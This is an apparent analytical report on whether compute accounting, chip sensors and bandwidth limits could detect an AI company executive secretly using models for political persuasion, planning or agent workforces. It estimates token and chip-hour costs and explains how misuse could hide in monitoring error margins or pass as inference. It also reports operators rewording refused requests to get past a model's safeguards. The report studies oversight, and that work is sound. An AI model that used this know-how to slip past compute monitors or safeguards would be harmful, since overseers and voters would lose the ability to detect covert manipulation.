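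Kimpson's single-chip monitor flags any departure from the declared work, whether or not it is training. When he left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts. It might therefore detect an undeclared model with an unusual pattern of activity, though he did not test this. It would be much less likely to detect a declared model answering different questions, or a version of the same model without safeguards, because the chip performs nearly the same arithmetic in each case.

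Other measurements provide even less evidence of what a chip is being used for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sends computing puzzles to a chip and times the answers. A late answer can show that the chip is busy with something else, even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. This could help find idle or overused chips, but it can't show whether a busy chip is serving customers or the executive.

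### Rules that leave inference free

Some proposals would make large training runs impractical while allowing inference to continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, proposes dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections between groups. Groups that train a model together have to exchange a proposed change for every weight, whereas groups that do inference exchange only text with the outside world.

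Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, each set of changes comes to about 810 gigabytes, and in the original training run the groups exchanged one set every 6.2 seconds. For inference, they estimate that a group could read about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each:

training: 405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

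inference: 40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as text inference. Newer techniques let groups of chips exchange less data less often, and Scher and Thiergart assume these cut the requirement 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second in each direction, which is enough for text inference but about a hundredth of what the training run would need even with that saving.

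Inspectors could check the network equipment with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing the developer's code. The limit would need adjusting as training methods improve, and it might be too low for images or video. Loading Llama through a connection this slow would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need faster access.

The limit would not hinder the executive, because a million tokens of his prompts or the model's answers would pass through the connection in 17 seconds. Scher and Thiergart do not claim to prevent this. They expect substantial danger to come from inference on existing models and say that later agreements may need to cover it.

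Inference-only verification has the same gap. A developer would use cryptographic methods to prove that its chips are doing very little besides running a permitted model. The simplest version proves only that a chip is idle. The verifier fills almost all of the chip's memory with random data at the start and asks for the data back at the end, which leaves the chip almost no room to store anything else in between. Extending such a proof to useful work currently relies on cryptography that would slow the work enormously. One proponent of the approach explicitly sets aside malicious use of the permitted model. That makes sense when the aim is to stop the development of more powerful models, but it excludes insiders who misuse the permitted model.

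### When training looks like inference

Training is less distinct from inference in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which this inference took 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own tests, with shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and over 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

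This could confuse a detector that looks for a beat about once a second. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generating attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for an advanced reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A five-minute recording could fall entirely within a round and contain no weight updates. A verifier who watched for longer would probably find the updates but could badly underestimate the size of the run. If generation takes 90% of the time, only about 3.5 million of the run's 34.7 million chip-hours would look like training, few enough to fit inside the month's remainder. None of the detection studies reports a separate result for reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in practice is unclear.

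The accounts offer some protection here because they count all chip-hours, whatever the chips are doing. The developer would still have to explain the other 31 million. If it declared them as ordinary inference, the verifier could re-run a sample on the declared model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights after every step, so the results should gradually stop matching. Gholipour and colleagues note that two software systems can calculate different probabilities for the same text from identical weights, so small changes might be hard to spot at first.

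Fine-tuning can cause the opposite problem, because it is clearly training but can use very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 42 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. On 64 chips, that takes about forty minutes. The month's remaining 7.2 million chip-hours could contain about 170,000 such jobs.

The size of a workload therefore matters more for accounting than whether it is training or inference. The table compares four undeclared workloads. All except the first, where only the total matters, are for models with 100 billion active parameters. The inference figures assume 10% utilisation.

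| Undeclared workload | Chip-hours | Compared with one month's 2% remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 34.7 million | 4.8 times as large |
| Inference on 30 trillion tokens | 16.7 million | 2.3 times as large |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 42 | About 1/170,000 |
| Inference on 1 million tokens | 0.6 | About 1/13,000,000 |

Power meters for whole data centres would not help much to detect the small fine-tuning job either. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations included four fine-tuning jobs in the legitimate background workload, each using slightly over 1% of the AI power. A job on 64 chips would use a far smaller share of a large facility's power.

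Sensors on individual chips have a better chance of detecting a short training run. Kimpson's monitor caught training episodes as short as five seconds, so a sensor on the right chip could probably detect a forty-minute job. But AI companies fine-tune models all the time, for customers and for their own research. A sensor could detect that somebody had changed a model's weights, but the verifier would have to examine the training text or the resulting model to find out whether the change had made it loyal to the executive.

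## How much inference persuasion and planning need

A detector that looks for training would miss an executive who uses the company's model without changing it. His campaign could still show up in the accounts if it needed enough inference to stand out. The best evidence of how much it might need comes from experiments in which chatbots try to change people's political views, because the researchers record both the length of the conversations and the change in opinion.

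### What chatbots do to political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants' agreement with the model's side averaged 9.4 percentage points higher than a control group's. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

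Opinions about candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Three rounds of messages with more than 2,300 Americans raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to a commentary on the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that this is "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

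Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Talking to a model that favoured a candidate, rather than one that favoured the opponent, raised the candidate's share by 2 to 3 points in the United States and by 6 to 10 points in Canada and Poland. These figures compare models that favoured opposing candidates, so each model alone had a smaller effect. In the United States, the conversations added 2.1 points to Kamala Harris's share and 1.4 points to Donald Trump's.

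Newer models have since out-persuaded skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after eight hours of coaching with it.

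The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. In the first experiment, it had averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from producing a lot of relevant information quickly. Even so, generating a 294-word reply takes very little of a data centre's computing power.

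### Counting the tokens

The median conversation in the first of the 2026 experiments had six turns. At three-quarters of a word per token, six replies of 294 words come to about 2,350 tokens. The other side adds little. In a separate American study, described below, participants typed about 22 words per message, or 30 tokens. If the model's instructions take up another 1,000 tokens, the whole conversation comes to:

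1,000 + 6 × (392 + 30) ≈ 3,500 tokens

This assumes that the system keeps its intermediate results between turns. If it instead reprocesses the instructions and the whole conversation before every reply, the total rises to about 15,000 tokens. An estimate of 10,000 tokens per conversation is therefore reasonable, and probably high for an efficient system.

Some methods of persuasion use more tokens. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change the participant's opinion most. The chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the second model chose one. With 20 candidates, the chatbot writes about 47,000 tokens in a six-turn conversation, and the second model has to read at least as many to score them. The total is close to 100,000 tokens, ten times the basic estimate.

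The extra work made the models modestly more persuasive, adding 2.3 points for two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. Someone paying for every token might prefer to hold more conversations instead.

### The price of a changed mind

Computing is a small part of the cost of persuading voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found Claude models about as persuasive as campaign videos in tests on more than 10,000 Americans. In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of only 281 words per conversation.

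The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents was inference. They estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, assuming that one conversation in twenty produced a lasting change of opinion, as in their first experiment. Recruiting people in other ways reduced this to between $48 and $53, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

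That comparison heavily favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate in a survey of 12 experts, whose median estimate was 14%. At the median estimate, an advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

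These estimates also count changes of opinion on a policy as votes. The five-point effect measures support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and someone can change their mind about that without changing how they vote. The American results from Lin and colleagues provide a stricter estimate. If a conversation adds 1.4 to 2.1 points to a candidate's share and a third of that lasts, a million conversations gain about 5,000 to 7,000 votes. At Chen and colleagues' prices of $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, each vote costs roughly $340 to $780.

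Even this may overstate how well chatbots persuade people outside a study. The participants in Lin and colleagues' American experiment had agreed to take part, and the researchers told them beforehand that the AI was neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the participants in their 2025 study, and warn that people may not choose to have long, demanding political conversations in ordinary life. In a real campaign, the other side will also be trying to persuade people, perhaps with its own chatbots.

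On the other hand, the 2026 experiments tested behaviour, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This suggests that a conversation can change what people do as well as what they say. The advantage might not carry over to voting, because a vote may come weeks after the conversation and after many other messages.

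Recruiting enough people is also difficult. In one of Chen and colleagues' trials, an advertisement offering a dollar for talking to the chatbot reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. A million conversations would need only a few chips for a month, but the campaign would have to advertise to about half the adults in the country.

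### What real influence operations achieved

AI companies have published some evidence about real covert campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. The table shows six of the operations.

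| Operation | Size | What the model did | Reach (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 social media accounts | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Built software, rewrote news and wrote false dossiers | 2 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
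| Lone operator in Kenya | One Claude account | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts | Wrote testimony and profiled politicians and journalists | 3 |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | One Claude account and a radio station | Wrote scripts, articles and staff contracts | 4 |

Anthropic reports that most of the content it found attracted little or no authentic engagement. The operations that reached the most real people distributed their material through state media, including radio and television. Publishing more did not bring a larger audience. The French agency's network, for example, published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

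These operations needed very little compute. If each of the French network's articles was 1,000 words long, and the model read a source of the same length for each, producing them all required about 24 million tokens. Processing those tokens on the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 13 chip-hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different accounts on X. One post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably made the difference, since the same model had written all the posts at the same time.

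The same report describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online, but despite the operation's large staff and planning, most had no engagement and no video had more than four views.

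This evidence is biased because companies can describe only the operations they catch. Anthropic says it often stops campaigns before they can build an audience, and that it can't directly observe what happens on other platforms. A successful campaign run by an insider on an unmonitored model would not appear in either company's reports. The operations in Anthropic's report also used models below its most capable classes.

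AI did replace some of the people a covert campaign needs, even if it couldn't supply an audience. Anthropic says that three Iranian operations used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and target lists that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. The Bangladeshi operator, working alone, produced a steady supply of false news. Money still matters, though. One of the Rybar user's proposals called for a network of local agents, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

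### An audience that the company already has

An AI company executive who could make the company's public chatbot favour his cause may not have to pay to advertise for participants. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If only 1% of them had one political conversation a day, that would be 1.2 million conversations, more than in the hypothetical campaign.

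Slanting the answers would also take almost no extra compute, because a slanted answer needs about as many tokens as a fair one. The company would be running these conversations anyway and would correctly declare them as customer use.

However, he would have to change a product that millions of people use, and many employees may be able to see its instructions and training. Users might also notice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased. An obvious slant could therefore weaken the campaign as well as expose it.

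### Why advice needs so little computing

The executive may not need to persuade the public to get beyond the reach of regulators and courts. He might gain more from winning over a few legislators, or from finding a weakness in the law before anyone else does. For that he needs good advice, which can be short.

A person's reading speed limits how much advice they can use directly. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 3.6 million words in 30 days, or about 4.8 million tokens. The hypothetical model can generate that much text in less than three chip-hours. A better model could make the advice much more valuable without making it any longer.

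Better advice may take more inference, for example if the model reasons at length before answering, compares many plans, or has copies of itself criticise a draft. If it processed 1,000 tokens for every token the executive read, a month of advice would take about 4.8 billion tokens, or 2,700 chip-hours, which four chips could supply in a month.

The case for worrying about this advice depends on future capabilities. Forethought imagined systems that could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. The persuasion experiments measure whether a model can change someone's opinion. They don't test whether it can help a planner choose whose opinion to change or anticipate how opponents will respond.

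Known influence operations have not been very successful, even with plans from current models. But the operators usually lacked a large audience or reliable allies, which a plan alone can't supply. Good advice could be more useful to the head of a large AI company, who may already have the money, political contacts and staff to act on it.

### Two campaigns in numbers

Two illustrative cases show the likely scale. In the first, a model holds one million conversations of 10,000 tokens each:

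1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tokens

In the second, 100 agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks with little supervision) each write 50 tokens a second for 30 days:

100 × 50 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 13 billion tokens

The agents would write about 2,700 times as much as the executive could read, so most of that text would have to be research, drafts and messages to one another, or go directly to other people.

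The second estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much the agents read. An agent that works for days builds up a long record of what it has found and done. If each of the 100 agents reprocessed a 100,000-token record from the beginning once a minute, together they would read 432 billion tokens in the month, more than 30 times what they wrote. Saving the intermediate results from earlier steps avoids most of this repetition.

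The table converts these cases into chip-hours for the hypothetical model, at 10% utilisation. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times as much compute. The last row is the extreme case, in which one person directs a million systems.

| Workload over 30 days | Tokens | Chip-hours | Chips running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million conversations | 10 billion | 5,600 | 8 |
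| The same conversations with 20 candidates per reply | 100 billion | 56,000 | 77 |
| 100 agents, counting only what they write | 13 billion | 7,200 | 10 |
| 100 agents that also reread their records every minute | 445 billion | 247,000 | 343 |
| One million agents, counting only what they write | 130 trillion | 72 million | 100,000 |

The first four workloads would need at most a few hundred chips. The last would occupy a fifth of the hypothetical developer's chips, so it would be hard to overlook. Whether misuse is large enough to show up in the accounts therefore depends much more on the number of agents than on the number of people the executive wants to persuade.

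### Would a public model do as well?

If an ordinary model is good enough, the executive could avoid his company's systems by subscribing to a competitor's chatbot or running an open-weight model on rented chips. His company's accounts would not change, but he would have no advantage over anyone else who did the same.

The evidence suggests that a public model would be nearly as persuasive as one trained with far more compute. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times the compute of the leading models would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute only 3.2 points. They also raised the effect of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9 by having it write 12 candidate replies at every turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Writing 12 replies with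 this model takes about as much compute as writing one with a 100-billion-parameter model.

However, that result depended on a leading model. The second model, which chose among the replies, was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so an outsider might struggle to reproduce the result with open-weight models alone.

Training methods could also give an insider an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although they believe the two were the same size. They warn that powerful people with privileged access to such methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. If a company develops a much more persuasive model and doesn't release it, its executives could use it before their opponents have anything comparable.

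Outside models also bring different risks of discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI could describe the influence operations because they could examine the requests the operators sent to their hosted services. An executive who used a competitor's chatbot could be discovered the same way. He could avoid this by running an open-weight model himself, as the Chinese operation did with DeepSeek and Qwen, but the model might be less capable.

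Safeguards make less difference than they might seem to. Claude refused some requests in the Malaysian and Central African operations, but the operators reworded them or changed their approach and continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly work with several models. A version without safeguards would still save an insider time and provide help that public models refuse outright. For example, Claude refused a request to get the security forces to act against real people by naming them as militants.

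Exclusive access to an unreleased model is probably most valuable for planning, which may need only a few chip-hours a month. A small improvement in persuasion may gain a few thousand votes, but finding a legal weakness that everyone else has missed could change the outcome of a whole campaign.

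## Whether that use would show in the company's total

A covert campaign of one million conversations needs about 10 billion tokens. Whether a verifier could see that use in a company's total depends on how much other computing the company does, and large AI companies now do an enormous amount.

### How much text AI companies process

Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month across all its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. At that rate, they process 10 billion tokens in about eight seconds. Much of this traffic comes from other companies' software through Google's programming interface (API). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that API traffic grew by 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

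Use by the companies' own staff is a better comparison, because an insider's sessions would probably be mixed in with it. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That is about 700 million each, so the whole campaign would match the ordinary use of 14 employees. Individual use can be far higher. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. A team of three at OpenAI used 603 billion tokens in 30 days while running about 100 coding agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*.

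| Who | Tokens in a month | Multiple of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All providers worldwide | 13 quadrillion | 1.3 million |
| Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion | 320,000 |
| Google, API only | 1.4 quadrillion | 140,000 |
| Meta's employees | 60 trillion | 6,000 |
| Team of three at OpenAI | 603 billion | 60 |
| OpenAI's heaviest user | 100 billion | 10 |

The world total is an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, which Epoch AI cites. The other figures are counts from the companies or from press reports about them.

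Token counts are only a rough measure of computing, because a small model summarising search results uses far less computing per token than a large model writing a political strategy. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind these totals. But even if the campaign's model used a hundred times as much computing per token as Google's average, the campaign would use only about 1/3,200 as much computing as Google's monthly traffic.

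### Where the computing goes

Companies disclose less about how they divide their chips between customers and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. R&D includes training, but in 2024 most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports that put 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% and 40%.

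Both splits come from financial reporting, so a verifier using meters might get different figures. Internal use is also hard to classify. When a researcher asks an agent to fix some code, the chips are doing inference, but the company may well book the cost as research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of internal use. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

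The team of three's bill works out at $2.16 per million tokens, which can be used to roughly convert those sums into tokens, although the price depends on the model and on how much of the text it has already processed. At that price, the campaign's 10 billion tokens cost about $22,000. The researcher at the 90th percentile would use that many tokens in three days, and the median researcher would use between 6 and 8 billion a month. Someone running a covert campaign could therefore use only slightly more than a typical researcher uses in a month.

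A verifier also couldn't use last month's figures as a baseline for normal use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rose from about $150–165 in July to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to a new model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

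OpenAI adds that its measurements cover "most, but not all" of its coding-agent use, because the tools change quickly. If a company can't measure all of its own staff's use, an outside verifier should expect gaps much larger than one campaign's use.

### The campaign as a share of the total

The campaign takes about 5,600 chip-hours on the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, at 10% utilisation. That is 0.0015% of the hypothetical developer's 360 million chip-hours for the month. A 2% remainder would be 7.2 million chip-hours, about 1,300 times the campaign's use.

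None of these assumptions is certain, but changing them has to make a very large difference before the campaign becomes visible:

| Active parameters | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Share of a 2% remainder | Share of a 0.5% remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 40% | 1,400 | 1/5,200 | 1/1,300 |
| 100 billion | 10% | 5,600 | 1/1,300 | 1/320 |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 56,000 | 1/130 | 1/32 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 556,000 | 1/13 | 1/3 |

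In the last row, the model is ten times as large and the chips run it very inefficiently. Even then, the verifier would have to explain 99.85% of the developer's chip-hours for the campaign to equal all the unexplained chip-hours. With the original assumptions, the verifier would have to explain 99.9985%. The tightest limit in the power study by Kimpson and colleagues left 3% of a chip's capacity unaccounted for.

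The comparison also depends on the developer's size, and half a million chips is low for a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI covers, had about 615,000. For a fleet of OpenAI's size, a 2% remainder is 25 million chip-hours a month, about 4,500 times what the campaign used. The campaign would fill a 2% remainder only at a company with fewer than about 390 chips.

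Accounting for inference separately would help a little. Suppose the hypothetical developer divides its chips evenly between inference and research, and the verifier can explain 99% of the inference but only 97% of the research, because failed and abandoned experiments are harder to trace. The unexplained use is then 1.8 million chip-hours for inference and 5.4 million for research, which add up to the same 2% of the total. Even if the verifier knows that the campaign must be on the inference side, the inference gap is still about 320 times too large to reveal it.

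### Checking the sum against real chips

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another and the time chips spend moving data. Epoch AI included both when it estimated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters. It adjusted its estimates to fit 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model with the same basic design.

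The world had 3.4 million chips of these two types at the end of 2025. Together they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, or 500 million a second if each request had 128,000 input tokens. That is about 5,900 or 150 output tokens a second per chip, so generating 10 billion would take between 470 and 19,000 chip-hours.

A GB200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, according to Epoch AI, so the higher figure equals about 47,000 of the hypothetical developer's chip-hours, or 1/150 of its remainder. That case includes far more work than the million conversations, because the model would also read 1.3 trillion tokens. A model three times the size of Kimi might need about three times as much computing, or 1/50 of the remainder.

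Sharing a server with other users lowers the cost further. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can use one fetch for many users at once. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for a rack of 72 chips, writing 1,000 tokens for each of B users takes about:

869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The formula holds up to about 870 users. When the rack already has 400 users, one more adds half a millisecond to more than a second of work, or less than 0.05%. The campaign's requests could therefore increase the measured chip-hours by an even smaller percentage than their share of the tokens.

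A user who had the whole rack to himself would use much more compute, because the chips would fetch all those weights for one person. Keeping the rack's 72 GB200 chips busy for a month would use the equivalent of about 130,000 of the developer's chip-hours. That is still only 1/55 of the remainder, although a rack that serves nobody else might attract attention for other reasons.

### Why longer observation helps so little

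Adding up the remainders over several months can reveal a slow training run, and in principle it could also reveal a campaign that continues month after month. After n months:

compute used by the campaign = n × monthly use

typical random error = √n × monthly random error

systematic error = n × monthly systematic error

The campaign uses 0.0015% of the developer's compute each month. If the rest of the developer's use varies randomly by one percentage point from month to month, the campaign would have to run for about 1.7 million months, or 140,000 years, before its cumulative use reached twice the random error in the total.

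That assumes quite a large random error. If the verifier's monthly estimate for each chip were instead wrong by about 10%, and the errors on different chips were independent, they would mostly cancel across half a million chips. The error in the total would then be 0.014%, and the campaign would stand out after 28 years.

Systematic error is worse because it accumulates as fast as the campaign's compute use. If the verifier assumes that the developer's chips achieve 40% utilisation but they achieve 40.001%, the accounts are wrong by about 9,000 chip-hours a month, which is more than the campaign uses. After ten years, both totals are 120 times as large, so the ratio between them is the same.

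Some systematic errors come from definitions rather than measurement. When Epoch AI estimated how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, it had to decide whether to include the chips that cloud companies use to run those developers' models for their own customers. The choice changes the estimates by around 10% to 25%. Longer monitoring can't settle this, so an agreement would have to specify which chips count toward each company's total.

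A second method with different weaknesses is more useful than extra months of the same measurements. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 as 384,000 H100-equivalents from its electricity use and 506,000 from its cloud spending, so at least one of the estimates was far off. For the end of 2025, the two estimates were only 6% apart. An inspector inside the data centres should do much better than an outside researcher, but would have to shrink even that 6% gap by a factor of about 4,000 to make it as small as the campaign's compute use.

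### How large misuse has to be

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for far larger uses of compute than the campaign. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would use 1.44 million chip-hours, about 260 times what the campaign used. They concede that if the verifier relies on physical sensors, small deployments "could hide in their margins of error", and that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They accept this limitation partly because a system that ignores small uses leaves governments less room for overreach.

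Larger misuse would eventually fill the remainder. At 10% utilisation, a chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so 7.2 million chip-hours are enough for the hypothetical model to process:

7.2 × 10⁶ × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 13 trillion tokens

Persuasion alone is unlikely to need this much compute, which would be enough for 1.3 billion conversations in a month, or about five for every adult in the United States. Agents could use it more easily. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 130 million tokens in 30 days, so 100,000 agents would use up the remainder. At ten agents to a chip, they would occupy 10,000 chips.

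The number of agents needed to fill the remainder could be much lower because agents also process input. The 100 coding agents at OpenAI made 7.6 million requests totaling 603 billion tokens, or about 79,000 tokens per request, and most of those tokens were probably input. If the hypothetical model had to process all of them from scratch, it would need 335,000 chip-hours, and about 2,100 such agents would fill the remainder. A covert workforce might start to show in the accounts at somewhere between a few thousand and 100,000 agents, depending on how much of this processing the system avoids by saving intermediate results.

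Compute accounting could therefore reveal Forethought's most extreme scenario, in which one person directs millions of AI systems. It would probably not detect a hundred AI advisers, because they would use 0.002% of the hypothetical developer's chip-hours, or about 0.07% if they constantly reread their records.

The size of the workforce makes it easier to notice, even when the developer declares it as ordinary inference and the remainder stays at zero. Thirteen trillion tokens is more than a fifth of what all of Meta's employees used in a month, so a verifier who saw one project of that size could reasonably ask what it was for. At the price the OpenAI team paid, it would cost about $28 million a month, and the finance department might ask too. A campaign that cost $22,000 would probably raise no questions.

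### More thinking and more capacity

The executive might want far more computing if models give better advice the longer they reason. Reading all day, he gets through about 4.8 million tokens a month, so the remainder would allow 2.7 million tokens of hidden work for every token he read. That is an extraordinary amount by current standards, but it may become feasible. Altman said on an OpenAI livestream that a little over six years earlier, the company's heaviest user had consumed only about 100,000 tokens a month, and use by one person has since grown a millionfold.

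If the best plans need that much reasoning, seeking political advice could look like a large research project. The executive would have to take thousands of chips from paying customers or from his own researchers, some of whom would notice. But a plan made with a thousandth of that computing may be good enough, especially if his opponents have only public models.

Working quickly could also expose him. If he used the campaign's 10 billion tokens in one day, they would be 1/43 of that day's 2% remainder of about 430 billion tokens, instead of 1/1,300 of the month's. Daily accounts are therefore better than monthly ones at finding a short burst of work, if the daily errors aren't much larger.

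As a developer's capacity grows, the same unexplained percentage leaves room for more agents. Epoch AI estimated in its November 2026 *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. If a verifier can't explain 2% of a developer's capacity, and that 2% has room for 100,000 agents, the same 2% would have room for 460,000 after another year like that one. An agreement might therefore do better to limit the unexplained capacity to a number of agents or tokens than to a fixed percentage.

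### Separate accounts for a restricted model

A verifier can make the campaign easier to see by comparing it with a smaller total. An unreleased or restricted model may run on relatively few chips. If the developer serves one from a separate pool of 2,000 chips, the pool supplies 1.44 million chip-hours a month, and the campaign uses:

5,600 ÷ 1,440,000 ≈ 0.4%

The campaign's share of the pool is about 250 times its share of the whole company. It is still below a 2% error, which would be 28,800 chip-hours, but that result now depends on the assumptions. If the model were ten times as large, or the chips a tenth as efficient, the campaign would use 3.9% of the pool. The 100 agents that reread their records every minute would need 247,000 chip-hours, or 17% of the pool, which would be hard to miss.

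Longer observation also becomes worthwhile. With independent errors of 10% on each chip, the random error across 2,000 chips would be about 0.22% a month. A continuing campaign would exceed twice the random error after two months, compared with 28 years in the accounts for the whole company. Systematic error would remain a problem, because the verifier would have to know a utilisation of 10% to within about 0.04 percentage points to find the campaign. This might be easier for one model on one type of chip than for everything a company does, but nobody has yet demonstrated such precision.

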